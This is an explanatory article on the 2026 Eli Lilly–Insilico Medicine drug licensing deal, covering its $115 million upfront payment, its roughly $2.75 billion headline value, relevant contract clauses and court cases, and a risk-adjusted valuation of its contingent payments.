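# Upfront and contingent payments in the Eli Lilly–Insilico Medicine deal

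## What did Lilly buy, and what did it agree to pay?

On 29 March 2026 Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company that designs drugs with generative artificial intelligence, announced an agreement with the American drug maker Eli Lilly. Lilly receives exclusive worldwide rights to a group of Insilico's oral drugs that have not yet entered human trials, and the two companies will search together for new drugs against biological targets that Lilly picks. Lilly pays $115 million at the start, which is about 4% of the possible total and the only part it owes whatever happens to the drugs. Further payments depend on how the drugs fare in trials, with regulators and on the market, and could bring the total to about $2.75 billion, the figure newspapers put in their headlines. Insilico would also receive a share of any sales.

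### The companies and their earlier agreements

Lilly, based in Indianapolis, is one of the world's largest drug companies and makes tirzepatide, the diabetes and obesity medicine it sells as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Insilico is far smaller, and its base is less clear. Its parent company is in the Cayman Islands, its stock is listed in Hong Kong, and trade reporters often place it in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Alex Zhavoronkov, who founded the company in 2014 and runs it, said in CNBC's *Eli Lilly reaches $2.75 billion deal with Insilico to bring AI-developed drugs* (2026) that Insilico develops its AI in Canada and the Middle East and does its early preclinical work in China.

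Insilico's AI, Pharma.AI, is a suite of programs that suggest targets (usually proteins that a drug might act on), generate molecules to fit them and help plan trials. Insilico sells subscriptions to the software, but most of its income comes from licensing out its own molecules and designing molecules for other companies. Insilico Medicine's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), which came out on the same day as the Lilly deal, reports revenue of $56.2 million for 2025 and research spending of $81.4 million. Lilly's initial payment is therefore about twice Insilico's 2025 revenue.

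Lilly first became a customer in 2023, when it licensed Insilico's software. Neither company announced the licence at the time, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly continues AI push, inking $100M-plus research pact with Insilico*. A software licence lets a drug company's chemists use the tools but does not cover any molecules they find with them.

The next agreement, on 10 November 2025, went further. Insilico would design and optimise compounds for Lilly against an agreed set of targets, and could receive more than $100 million. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico and Lilly enter a research and licensing collaboration* (2025) includes royalties on future sales in that total, although some reporters added them on top. The company left royalties out of the total it gave in March 2026, so the two figures are not quite comparable. This hardly matters, because the March figure, announced less than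 five months later, is roughly 25 times the November one.

In between, Lilly bought shares in Insilico, which listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025. The law firm Cooley's *Insilico Medicine Announces HK$2.28 Billion IPO* (2025) names Lilly among 15 cornerstone investors, who commit in advance to buy a set amount of stock. Together the 15 put in $115 million. Lilly's upfront payment three months later was also $115 million, but the two sums are unrelated. Pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance* cites the Financial Times as describing Lilly as a major investor in Insilico through its Asian venture capital arm. So when Lilly signed in March, it had used Insilico's software for about three years, had a research project running with the company, and owned part of it.

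### A licence to existing drugs and a search for new ones

The March agreement combines two transactions that drug companies often make separately. One is an asset licence, a purchase of rights to existing molecules. In its filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, Insilico Medicine (2026) described the molecules as "potentially best-in-class, novel oral therapeutics in preclinical development for certain indications". An indication is a disease or condition that a drug is meant to treat. Lilly has the exclusive worldwide right to develop, manufacture and sell the drugs. Under a licence like this, the seller normally keeps the patents, and the buyer runs and pays for the clinical trials.

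The phrase "for certain indications" may mean that each drug is intended for a disease the companies prefer not to name. It could also mean that Lilly has rights to only some uses of a molecule and Insilico keeps the others. The first reading fits the grammar better, and reporters took it that way, but only the contract would settle the question.

The other transaction is a research collaboration to find new molecules. Lilly chooses the targets, Insilico applies Pharma.AI to them, and Lilly contributes its knowledge of the diseases and its experience in development. The companies mention "multiple" programs but give no number. Andrew Adams, who heads molecule discovery at Lilly, seems to have been referring mainly to this collaboration in Insilico Medicine's press release, since he talked about novel mechanisms and finding promising candidates faster, and hardly mentioned the drugs Lilly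 had just licensed. Zhavoronkov told CNBC that Insilico will also join Gateway Labs, Lilly's community for young biotech companies.

### Where the drugs stand on the way to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target. Chemists screen for "hits", molecules with some measurable activity against it, develop the best of them into "leads", and adjust those until one molecule has the right mix of potency, safety and behaviour in the body. The company then chooses that molecule as its preclinical candidate, which goes into the safety studies that regulators require before human trials. Insilico had named 28 preclinical candidates by March 2026, and says its projects take 12 to 18 months on average to reach one. Its estimates for other developers vary. *Insilico Unveils Portfolio of Unique Cardiometabolic Assets* (2025) gave 2.5 to 4 years, the November release about Lilly three days later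 gave three to six years, and the annual results gave 4.5 years.

Once the safety studies are done, the company asks a regulator for permission to begin human trials, through an investigational new drug application, or IND. Three phases of trials follow. The descriptions here follow the glossary in Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026):

- **Phase 1** tests safety in healthy volunteers or patients. Researchers find out what dose people tolerate and how the body absorbs and clears the drug.
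- **Phase 2** gives the drug to a limited number of patients, to look for side effects, settle on a dose and get a first reading of whether it works.
- **Phase 3** repeats the exercise in a larger population across many sites, to collect enough evidence for a regulator to judge the drug.

If Phase 3 goes well, the company applies for approval, which it needs before it can sell the drug. Most drugs never reach approval, which is the main reason a promise of $2.6 billion is worth much less than $2.6 billion.

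None of the drugs that Lilly licensed had entered Phase 1 when it signed, but it is unclear how close they were. In Insilico's pipeline charts, the preclinical stage covers everything from choosing a target to the last safety study before an IND, so a molecule in "preclinical development" could be months or years from its first human trial.

Insilico took four years to move ISM5411, a treatment for inflammatory bowel disease, from preclinical candidate to Phase 2. It nominated the drug in November 2021, finished two Phase 1 trials around the start of 2025, and dosed the first Phase 2 patient in December 2025. At that pace, a candidate that Lilly licensed in March 2026 would reach Phase 2 in about 2030 and would still have to go through Phase 3 and regulatory review. Insilico's most advanced drug, the lung treatment rentosertib, entered Phase 3 in July 2026, and the company has not yet brought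 a drug to market.

### The payments

An **upfront payment** is money due on signing or soon after. Lilly agreed to pay Insilico $115 million upfront, which Insilico keeps even if every molecule in the agreement fails.

A **milestone payment** is a fixed sum that is due only if a stated event occurs. Development milestones are tied to progress through clinical trials, regulatory milestones usually to approvals, and commercial milestones to sales above some threshold. Insilico already collects milestone payments from other partners. For example, Stemline Therapeutics licensed a cancer drug called ISM9682 from Insilico and owed it a payment when the first patient received the drug in a Phase 1 trial. Insilico has reported receiving the money.

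A **royalty** is a percentage of a drug's net sales that goes to the licensor, in this case Insilico. "Tiered" means that the rate changes with sales. With invented rates of 5% on the first $500 million of annual sales and 8% on everything above that, a drug that sold $1 billion in a year would earn Insilico $25 million plus $40 million, or $65 million.

The **headline value** of a deal is the upfront payment plus every possible milestone payment. It leaves out royalties, and it makes no allowance for the chance that a milestone never arrives or for the years before it does. For this deal the headline value is about $2.75 billion. The **upfront share** is the upfront payment divided by the headline value:

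$115 million ÷ $2,750 million ≈ 4.2%

Besides the $115 million that Lilly owes at the start, the deal includes about $2.635 billion in milestone payments, almost $23 for every upfront dollar. Those payments and the royalties make up the deal's **contingent value**, the part that depends on later events.

News reports differ on whether the $2.75 billion total includes the upfront payment. BioWorld's *Lilly taps Insilico AI in $2.75B deal to expand pipeline options* (2026) says Insilico could receive $115 million up front plus $2.75 billion in milestone payments, which would make the headline value $2.865 billion. TechTarget's *Eli Lilly expands Insilico pact with $2.75B AI drug discovery deal* gives a figure of up to $2.6 billion in milestones, which is consistent with a $2.75 billion total that includes the upfront payment. BioPharma Dive's account could be read either way.

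Insilico's own wording favours TechTarget. The company wrote that milestones "could bring the total deal value to approximately" $2.75 billion, after an upfront payment of $115 million and with tiered royalties in addition. If milestones bring a total *to* some figure, then what came before them is part of that figure. Insilico also adds up its other contracts in this way. In the annual results it put the maximum value of its agreements on seven earlier drugs at $2,174.8 million, made up of $130.3 million in upfront payments and $2,044.5 million in milestones. The two parts sum exactly to the total, and there are no royalties in it. (On BioWorld's reading the upfront share would be 4.0% rather than 4.2%, so little of the later argument depends on this.)

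Some companies add early, likely milestones to the upfront payment and announce the total as **near-term payments**, which makes the opening sum look bigger and deals harder to compare. In January 2026 Insilico signed a cancer research agreement with the French drug maker Servier, and pharmaphorum reported that Servier had paid $32 million upfront. In its annual report, Insilico described the same money as "up to" $32 million in upfront and near-term research payments, so the upfront payment alone must be smaller by an unknown amount. Insilico described the $115 million from Lilly only as an upfront payment.

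### Did Lilly get a GLP-1 drug?

Insilico's announcement does not name any drugs or diseases. Shortly before it came out, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Lilly would acquire exclusive rights to sell a GLP-1 drug for diabetes. GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that prompts the body to release insulin and reduces appetite; the best known is semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic. Jaiswal (2026), in *Eli Lilly to sign $2 billion deal for AI drug development*, relayed the story for Reuters and noted that the agency could not immediately verify it. The unnamed people correctly gave the upfront payment as $115 million before Insilico had published it, which suggests they had seen the terms or spoken to someone who had. They gave the total only as "more than $2 billion".

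Insilico had two drugs that would fit, both of which act on the GLP-1 receptor. They were among eight oral molecules for metabolic and heart disease that it had presented in early November 2025, with a business development contact for interested buyers. One was a once-daily pill already in the safety studies that precede an IND. The other, for once-weekly dosing, was at a slightly earlier stage. It is unclear from Jaiswal's summary of the Financial Times story which of them Lilly was buying.

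Insilico's August 2026 pipeline table offers a clue to which drugs Lilly licensed. Two rows list an "Undisclosed Partner", but they cannot both refer to Lilly. One row is for a pain drug that blocks a sodium channel called Nav1.8. Its territory column reads "ex-Greater China" because Insilico still holds the rights everywhere else. Insilico explains in the same document that it licensed out the Greater China rights in 2025. Lilly's licence is worldwide and dates from 2026, so it cannot cover this drug. The other row is for the once-weekly GLP-1 drug. Its territory column is blank because Insilico has kept no rights to the drug, which is consistent with an exclusive worldwide licence.

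The dates also fit, because two tables that Insilico published apparently show its pipeline before and after the Lilly deal. In the first, published with its annual results on 29 March, 16 programs were labeled "Global", meaning that Insilico held all the rights, and there was one undisclosed partner. The second, in the annual report of 28 April, lists the same programs, but 15 are "Global" and there are two undisclosed partners, so Insilico signed away one whole program between the two tables. Over the same interval, its running total for the value of all major contracts since 2021 rose from more than $4.6 billion to more than $7.5 billion. The Lilly deal accounts for nearly all of that increase of about $2.9 billion.

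Lilly most likely licensed the once-weekly drug, but this is an inference. Insilico lists the partner in that row as "undisclosed", and another buyer could have signed a smaller licence in the same month. Insilico may have withheld Lilly's name, even though the deal was public, because naming Lilly there would have revealed which drug it had licensed, and the companies had chosen to keep that quiet.

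Lilly must have bought more than a single GLP-1 drug, because the press release refers to a portfolio of programs across several therapeutic areas. Only one drug in the table went to Lilly, but the table covers "selected" candidates, so the other drugs in the deal may never have been on it. The once-daily GLP-1 pill was already missing in March, so the tables don't show whether Lilly has that too.

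### What the companies have not published

BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico's AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B* pointed out at the time that the partners had given no breakdown of the contingent payments. In its interim report five months later Insilico repeated the same two totals and added no detail. Anyone who wants to value the deal has to make assumptions about the following:

- **The milestone schedule.** Neither the events nor the sums attached to them are public, nor how the $2.635 billion divides between development, regulatory and commercial milestones. A payment for starting a Phase 1 trial might arrive within a year or two. One for reaching some level of annual sales is unlikely before the late 2030s, if it comes at all.
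- **The royalty rates**, with the sales levels at which they change and the number of years for which Lilly would pay them.
- **The number of programs**, both the drugs under licence and the research projects to come. If the $2.635 billion covers five programs, each could earn up to $527 million on average; if it covers ten, about $264 million.
- **The split of the $115 million** between the licence and the research. TechTarget described the whole sum as a payment for access to Pharma.AI. Insilico attached it to the agreement as a whole, and since Lilly also received rights to existing drugs, some of the money was presumably for those. The split affects when Insilico may count the money as revenue, and it also affects any comparison with other deals, because buyers pay for a finished molecule on different terms from a search that has yet to begin.

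## Why do drug licences pay little upfront and promise much later?

Companies that license early-stage drugs usually defer most of the price. Freshfields' *Tech transactions*, a law firm's guide to research contracts, attributes this to high potential value combined with a high risk of failure. The upfront payment can cover work the seller has already done, and the rest depends on success. The appeal to the buyer is clear, but the seller's reasons for agreeing are less obvious, since the seller is usually the smaller company and the one that needs the money.

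### Who can afford a failure?

Suppose a hypothetical drug that has not yet entered human trials has a 25% chance of getting through its early trials (Phases 1 and 2). If it does, it has a 60% chance of getting through Phase 3 and winning approval, so its overall chance of approval is 15%. A buyer could pay the seller $100 million on signing and nothing more, or pay $20 million on signing, $80 million when Phase 3 starts and $400 million on approval.

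| What happens to the drug | Chance | Seller receives: single payment | Seller receives: milestone contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in early trials | 75% | $100m | $20m |
| Fails in Phase 3 or at review | 10% | $100m | $100m |
| Wins approval | 15% | $100m | $500m |
| Average | | $100m | $100m |

The two contracts cost the buyer the same on average, ignoring the years between payments. But the milestone contract has a headline value of $500 million, with 4% of it upfront, about the same share as in the Lilly deal.

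A seller with only one drug would much prefer the single payment. Under the milestone contract, it has a three in four chance of ending up with $20 million, which may not be enough to start again. A company of Lilly's size has many drugs in development, so one failure makes little difference to it. If the only aim were to put the risk where it does least harm, the buyer would pay everything upfront. Risk sharing alone therefore doesn't explain milestones, though it is often given as the reason for them.

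It does help explain why sellers insist on some money at the start. Lilly's $115 million would pay for about 17 months of Insilico's research at its 2025 rate of spending. Insilico can more easily risk not receiving the rest of the price than a company with one drug could, because it has dozens of candidates and several other partners.

Risk may also be why contracts contain both milestones and royalties. In *Milestone Payments or Royalties?*, Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve (2008) worked out mathematically which licence terms are best for a seller, and concluded that only a risk-averse seller should ask for both. A milestone can arrive years before the first royalty, and a development milestone is due even if the drug later sells badly.

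### The right to stop

Suppose that early trials of the invented drug cost the buyer $50 million, Phase 3 costs $300 million, and the drug is worth $2 billion to the buyer if regulators approve it. A buyer that had to commit to all the trials in advance would lose money on average, even if the seller gave the drug away. A buyer that can stop after a bad early result pays for Phase 3 only a quarter of the time:

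- Committed to all the trials: 15% × $2,000m − $50m − $300m = **−$50m**
- Free to stop: 15% × $2,000m − $50m − (25% × $300m) = **+$175m**

The right to stop is therefore worth $225 million, more than the whole project. In finance, an option is the right to buy something later at a price fixed now, and milestones work like instalments on one. Under the milestone contract, the buyer pays $20 million for the rights and $50 million for the early trials. If the trials go badly, it stops and loses $70 million, compared with $150 million under the single payment. If they go well, it pays the $80 million milestone and the cost of Phase 3 for a chance at an approved drug.

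Trigeorgis simulated a licence for a typical biotech company, using a tree of possible rises and falls in the project's value. Most of the option's value went to whichever side paid for development and controlled the decision to continue or abandon the project, which in a standard licence is the buyer. Trigeorgis also found different combinations of upfront payments, milestones and royalties that were worth the same overall, so a low upfront share does not by itself make a deal bad for the seller.

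Milestones have a cost of their own, however: they can lead a buyer to drop a drug that is worth developing. Say the early trials succeed, but a rival launches something better, and the invented drug would now be worth only $700 million on approval. Phase 3 is still a good investment, with an average profit of 60% × $700m − $300m = $120 million. For a buyer that also owes the milestones, the sum is different:

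60% × ($700m − $400m) − $300m − $80m = **−$200m**

That buyer stops unless the seller agrees to take less. A buyer that had paid $100 million on signing would carry on, because stopping would not get that money back.

Royalties can do similar damage, because taking a cut of every sale leaves the buyer less reason to promote the drug. *Tacit Knowledge and the Structure of License Contracts* (2014), an empirical study of biomedical licences, cites theoretical work that recommends other terms, such as minimum annual fees, to offset this.

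### What each side knows

The seller knows more about its molecule than the buyer does, including which experiments were hard to repeat and which of its chemists had doubts. Another drug might look the same on paper but have only a 5% chance of getting through early trials, and its owner might know this. To that owner, the milestone contract is worth $36 million on average, against $100 million for the owner of the better drug. Both would gladly take $100 million in cash. A buyer that offers cash should therefore expect to attract bad drugs, a problem economists call adverse selection. A seller that chooses milestones over cash signals confidence in a way that the owner of a bad drug would find expensive to copy.

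This probably explains only a little of the Lilly deal. Nearly every seller of an early drug accepts milestones, so a buyer learns little when one more does. Buyers also inspect what they are buying. On Insilico Medicine's earnings call in August 2026, an executive said that 60 to more than 100 people usually examine a molecule before a company licenses it. Lilly already knew Insilico's work, too. The research programs had no finished molecule yet, so Insilico could not have had private knowledge about one.

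Disagreement about a drug's chances may matter more. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, said on the call that none of its candidates had yet failed in the safety studies before human trials, where about 30% traditionally do. If Insilico expects its drugs to beat the average and Lilly does not, a milestone payment is worth more to Insilico than Lilly expects it to cost. For example, if Insilico put the odds of approval at 25% and Lilly put them at 15%, a $400 million approval milestone would be worth $100 million to Insilico and have an expected cost of $60 million to Lilly. Both would prefer it to an $80 million cash payment, and it would add more to the deal's headline value.

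Crama and colleagues modelled a licence in which the buyer knows what the drug is worth to it and the seller does not. The seller sets the terms but has limited control over how hard the buyer works on the drug. A high fixed price would drive away a buyer who values the drug less, while a low one would undercharge a buyer who values it more. The seller does best by varying the terms with the buyer's valuation. The more the buyer values the drug, the less the seller should be involved in its development, whether directly or through royalties. This means a buyer with a high valuation pays more in fixed sums and keeps more of the proceeds.

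In the same model, limited control over the buyer's effort does not by itself hurt the seller, although it can when the seller also doesn't know how much the drug is worth to the buyer. Roughly, a seller that knew this value could charge it as a fixed price, and the buyer would work hard because it would keep everything it earned afterwards.

By this reasoning, a large upfront payment suggests that the buyer is convinced. It may also mean that rivals were bidding, which Insilico says it tries to arrange. A small upfront share is harder to interpret because the model lets the seller set the terms, and Insilico was probably too small to dictate them to Lilly. Such models are also hard to test because companies keep most licences private. *Tacit Knowledge and the Structure of License Contracts* notes the shortage of data from actual contracts.

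### What if Lilly shelves a drug that works?

The buyer runs the trials and may prefer to spend its money on something else, so the seller can lose most of its possible income even if the drug works.

An Insilico executive, probably Zhavoronkov (the transcript does not name the speaker), raised this risk on the August call when an HSBC analyst asked about profits. The executive said a medium-sized drug company without 100 programs of its own may be a better partner than a giant if it turns the drug into a treatment "rather than taking it to Phase 2 and then deprioritizing it". The remark was about large drug companies in general and did not mention Lilly.

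If Lilly licensed Insilico's once-weekly GLP-1 pill, as seems likely, the pill must compete for money and staff with Lilly's other work on obesity and diabetes, for which it already sells tirzepatide. Lilly may well want a weekly pill for patients who dislike injections. But if the pill is only as good as something Lilly already owns, Lilly would have less reason to finish it than a company with no such drug. A larger upfront payment would have protected Insilico's income in that case but would not have given Lilly a reason to continue.

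Another small company has already sued Lilly over this. In 2017 Lilly licensed rezpegaldesleukin, a drug for autoimmune diseases, from Nektar Therapeutics. Lilly later bought Dermira, which had a competing drug, for $1.1 billion. Lilly ended the $400 million Nektar agreement in April 2023, and Nektar sued that August, according to Endpoints News' *Nektar sues Lilly, claiming its interest in biotech’s autoimmune drug ‘waned dramatically’*. The Daily Journal's *Nektar tells jury Lilly acquisition doomed drug partnership* (2026) reports that Nektar's chief executive, Howard Robin, told the jury that Lilly had lost interest after buying Dermira. Lilly's lawyers replied that ending the agreement had not harmed Nektar, according to Law360's *Eli Lilly 'Sabotaged' Rezpeg's Development, Nektar Tells Jury*.

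In September 2026 the jury found that Lilly had breached the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten duty not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. It awarded Nektar $90 million. Nektar had asked for $1 billion, according to Law360's *Eli Lilly Hit With $90M Verdict In Nektar's Rezpeg Breach Suit*.

*Turning the Tables in R&D Licensing Contracts*, by Taneri and Crama, analyses several ways a contract can let the seller leave the deal, including options for one partner to buy the other out or buy the project back. A right to buy back a shelved drug is useful only if the seller can pay for the next trials or find someone who will. By the time the seller gets the drug back, some of the patent's life has gone, and other companies may wonder why the first buyer gave up.

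### The clauses that decide whether money is owed

The termination, efforts and milestone clauses in the Lilly–Insilico contract are not public. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Insilico, published a summary that gives the same totals as the press release but none of these clauses. In other contracts, a lot can depend on them.

A termination-for-convenience clause lets the buyer end a licence without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. The rights typically return to the seller, and the buyer owes nothing for milestones the drug has not reached.

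Sellers therefore ask for a diligence clause, in which the buyer promises to keep working on the drug, often with "commercially reasonable efforts". How much this protects the seller depends on how the contract defines those words. Nektar and Eli Lilly's *License Agreement* (2017) defines them as the effort a company normally gives to a comparable product of its own, given profitability, competition and other factors it considers in "making product portfolio decisions". A buyer with a better drug in its portfolio could argue that such a definition allows it to slow down. If Insilico's contract uses similar language, Insilico has weak protection against shelving.

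Sellers can get a stricter definition of the effort a buyer must make. Alexion, a maker of drugs for rare diseases, bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million upfront and up to $800 million in eight milestone payments. The contract measured Alexion's efforts by what a similar company would do in its place. Alexion ended the drug program, and in 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that it had broken its promise to make those efforts. Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million* (2025) explains that this outside standard left Alexion no room to deprioritise the drug.

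The damages, set in June 2025, were less than a quarter of the $800 million. The judge weighted each milestone by the chance that it would be met. In *Calculating Earnout Damages*, Hu, Zutshi and Graham (2025) advise companies drafting milestones to expect this method, which also discounts for time. A seller that wins in court may therefore recover only what its milestones were worth on average, calculated much as investors value a deal.

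Some sellers that sue recover nothing. Napo Pharmaceuticals argued that Salix had not tried hard enough to develop Napo's drug crofelemer for uses beyond diarrhoea in people with HIV. A New York court dismissed that claim before trial, and a jury sided with Salix on Napo's remaining claims in 2014, according to Mondaq's *License Agreement Diligence Obligations Fuly Met For Fulyzaq®*.

How a contract defines a milestone can matter as much as its efforts clause. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Makes Earnouts Less Risky for Buyers* (2026) describes the price as $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion in milestones. Each regulatory milestone required a "510(k)" clearance, which American regulators give to devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After the purchase, regulators closed that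 route for the robot's first intended use and required a more demanding review.

In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument by Auris's former shareholders that Johnson & Johnson should have pursued the milestone by the new route. It held that the parties could have foreseen the change and that the implied covenant could not rewrite the contract's terms on 510(k) clearance. But the shareholders won most of the case. The contract required Johnson & Johnson to give the robot the same effort as its "priority" devices, so the company could not demote it whenever its business interests changed. The court also upheld a finding of fraud. The lower court had awarded more than $1 billion; the final judgment, entered on 26 January 2026, was about $811 million, according to the shareholders' law firm, Selendy Gay (2026).

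The Alexion and Auris cases both come from acquisitions, in which the former shareholders had sold the whole company and could not take the product back. A licensor often can, so a buyer such as Lilly can argue that ending a licence did little damage, and sellers in licence disputes may recover less. Royalties also depend on how the contract defines its terms. *9th Circ. Undoes $278M Eli Lilly Payment In Insulin Case* (Weld, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an appeals court ruled that Lilly did not owe an Arizona company $278 million in insulin royalties, because their agreement did not cover the products in question.

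### Is the $2.75 billion headline misleading?

Insilico has the most to gain from publishing a large total. On the August call, Leah Liu, its head of capital markets, put the combined value of its 16 licensing and collaboration deals at $11 billion and said it accounted for about 7% of the value of all drug licences out of China in the first half of 2026. Such figures help a young company attract investors and more partners, who cannot see the contracts. Lilly gains less, but it pays nothing extra unless the drugs succeed, and other small companies may be keener to deal with a buyer known for large totals.

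Negotiators can also raise a deal's headline value at little cost. If both sides think a drug has a 2% chance of reaching some very high level of sales, a $50 million milestone for reaching it is worth $1 million on average. If the seller gave up $1 million of its upfront payment in exchange for that milestone, the headline value would rise by $49 million while the deal's expected value stayed the same.

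The headline value is a true maximum, at least before royalties, and Insilico's announcement did not present it as anything more. The full amount is due only if every program meets every condition. If the deal covered five drugs, each with an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance that regulators would approve all five would be 1 in 100,000. Some of the milestones also depend on sales.

The announcement was therefore accurate, but news headlines about a "$2.75 billion deal" were misleading, because most readers would take the figure for a price. Liu went further than the announcement when she told investors that Insilico had "$10.6 billion more to capture in future milestones" across all its deals, although Insilico will almost certainly never receive most of that money.

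## What are the contingent payments worth today?

With industry-average success rates and a plausible payment schedule, the $2.635 billion of possible milestone payments was worth about $50 million when Lilly and Insilico signed the deal, and the royalties were worth perhaps $25 million more. Both estimates depend on guesses about the undisclosed terms. Optimistic guesses put the combined value above $200 million, which is still a small fraction of the headline figure.

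### The formula

Investors usually value promises like these by their risk-adjusted net present value, or rNPV. They multiply each payment by the chance that it falls due, then reduce it for the wait:

**rNPV = U + Σ [p × M ÷ (1 + r)^t] + Σ [p × R ÷ (1 + r)^t]**

U is the upfront payment, M is a milestone payment, and R is one year's royalties. The variable p is the chance that a payment falls due, t is the number of years until then, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return an investor could expect elsewhere. Σ means "add these up for every payment".

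For example, a $100 million milestone that is five years away and has a 20% chance of falling due pays $20 million on average. An investor who earns 10% a year needs $12.4 million now to have $20 million in five years, so the milestone is worth $12.4 million today.

The discount rate accounts for the wait and for risks that affect all investments at once, such as a recession. It should not include the risk that the drug fails, because p already accounts for that. An investor who uses a 25% rate "because biotech is risky" and also multiplies by p counts the risk of failure twice.

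### How many drugs get through?

The chances of success in the table below come from records of past drugs. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives a success rate for each stage from Phase 1 on, based on a commercial database that followed 10,954 development programs between 2014 and 2023. The least reliable number in the table is the 70% for the safety studies before human trials. It comes from a 30% failure rate that Zhavoronkov quoted on Insilico Medicine's August call and attributed to a 2010 paper by Steven Paul.

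| Stage | Share that pass | Share of preclinical candidates still alive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety studies before human trials | 70% | 70% |
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 33.1% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 9.3% |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 5.1% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 4.7% |

So about one preclinical candidate in 21 reaches the market. Phase 2 does the most damage.

These rates have been falling. The best-known estimate, from 2014, is that 10.4% of drugs that entered Phase 1 eventually won approval. Later updates put the figure at 9.6%, then 7.9%, and Chancellor's estimate is 6.7%. The biggest change is in Phase 1, where the pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies now looking for early signs of benefit in Phase 1 and dropping weak drugs there instead of paying for a larger trial. The decline may have stopped recently. Roland (2026)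 writes in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates did not change between the last two annual reports.

The table may understate any single molecule's chance of approval, because Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate program. A drug that fails in four diseases and wins approval in a fifth counts as four failures and one success, although its licensor would probably collect an approval milestone. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) object to biases in the usual phase-by-phase method. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, they instead compare the number of drugs entering Phase 1 with the number that win a first approval.

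The table includes some of the drugs that buyers shelve, because a program that a company drops for business reasons counts as a failure in these data, just like one that harms patients. The chance of a milestone payment therefore needs no further reduction for shelving, unless Lilly is more likely than other companies to shelve these particular drugs.

### A worked example

The schedule below and the royalty terms that follow are invented. The payments must total $2,635 million, and for simplicity they all belong to one drug that is ready for its last safety studies. A quarter of approved drugs are assumed to meet the sales targets, and the discount rate is 10%.

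| Event | Payment | Year | Chance | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 starts | $25m | 1 | 70% | $15.9m |
| Phase 2 starts | $50m | 2.5 | 33.1% | $13.0m |
| Phase 3 starts | $110m | 5 | 9.3% | $6.3m |
| Approval | $450m | 9 | 4.7% | $8.9m |
| Sales targets met | $2,000m | 13 | 1.2% | $6.8m |
| **Total** | **$2,635m** | | | **$51.0m** |

Multiplying the $450 million approval milestone by 4.7% gives $21.1 million. Discounting that at 10% a year for nine years means dividing it by 2.36, which gives a value today of $8.9 million.

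Most of the milestones' value comes from the small early payments. The first two total $75 million, which is 3% of the total milestone payments but 57% of their value today. The sales milestones make up 76% of the total but only 13% of the value. The real schedule is secret, which matters a lot because moving $100 million from the sales targets to the start of Phase 1 would more than double the value of the milestones without changing the headline total.

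Risk reduces the value of the contingent payments more than delay does. Without discounting, the average payout on this schedule would be $89 million, about 3.4% of the maximum. Discounting for the delay then reduces that by a bit over 40%. Even if Lilly were certain to pay every milestone in full on these dates, the $2.635 billion would be worth only about $900 million today.

Suppose an approved drug sells an average of $2 billion a year for ten years, starting in year 10, and Lilly pays Insilico a 10% royalty on those sales. Insilico would receive an average of $200 million a year. That income is worth $521 million today if approval is certain, and $24 million if the chance of approval is 4.7%.

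The contingent payments are therefore worth about $75 million, and the whole deal about $190 million. The upfront payment makes up 60% of that expected value but only 4.2% of the headline figure.

### What would change the answer?

Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change | Milestones | Royalties | Upfront payment as share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
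| None | $51m | $24m | 60% |
| Phase 2 success of 40%, not 28% | $60m | $35m | 55% |
| Every approved drug meets all sales targets and sells $5bn a year | $71m | $61m | 46% |
| Sales milestones are 64% of the headline, not 73% | $67m | $24m | 56% |
| Royalty of 6%, not 10% | $51m | $15m | 64% |
| Approval two years later, with royalties ending on the same date | $48m | $18m | 64% |
| Discount rate of 15% | $42m | $13m | 68% |

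A higher Phase 2 success rate would make sense for the GLP-1 pill that Lilly probably licensed. Many drugs fail in Phase 2 because their target turns out not to matter for the disease, but the GLP-1 receptor's role is well established. The research programs, however, could involve targets that no approved drug has acted on.

The disease also makes a large difference. By Chancellor's count, 14.8% of metabolic drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market, but only 5.4% of endocrine ones. Obesity is often called a metabolic disease and diabetes an endocrine one, and a GLP-1 drug can treat both, so either rate could apply. The payments due at approval or later, including royalties, would be worth $89 million at the metabolic rate and $32 million at the endocrine rate, compared with $40 million in the example.

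If Insilico's drugs keep passing every safety study before human trials, the 70% becomes 100% and the contingent value rises from $75 million to $108 million. Using the 75% Phase 1 pass rate that Roland reports for a small group of AI-enabled programs would instead raise the $75 million to about $110 million.

The row on sales milestones comes from Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), which draws on the law firm's own database of more than 200 licences and collaborations. In the early-stage deals of 2025, sales milestones made up a median of 64% of the headline value, and development milestones 33%. The example uses 73% and 23%, which happen to be the medians for 2024. If Lilly's contract is typical of 2025, the example undervalues its milestones by about $16 million.

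The example assumes generous royalties. Goodwin found that royalties in the median early-stage deal of 2025 started at 4.5% and rose to 8% in the highest tier. On the same sales, those rates would bring Insilico between $11 million and $20 million, rather than $24 million. Average sales of $2 billion a year are also high for a typical approved drug, but they could be far too low for a successful obesity pill, and royalties are not capped. At a 10% royalty rate, a single drug selling $20 billion a year would earn Insilico more every two years than the deal's entire headline value.

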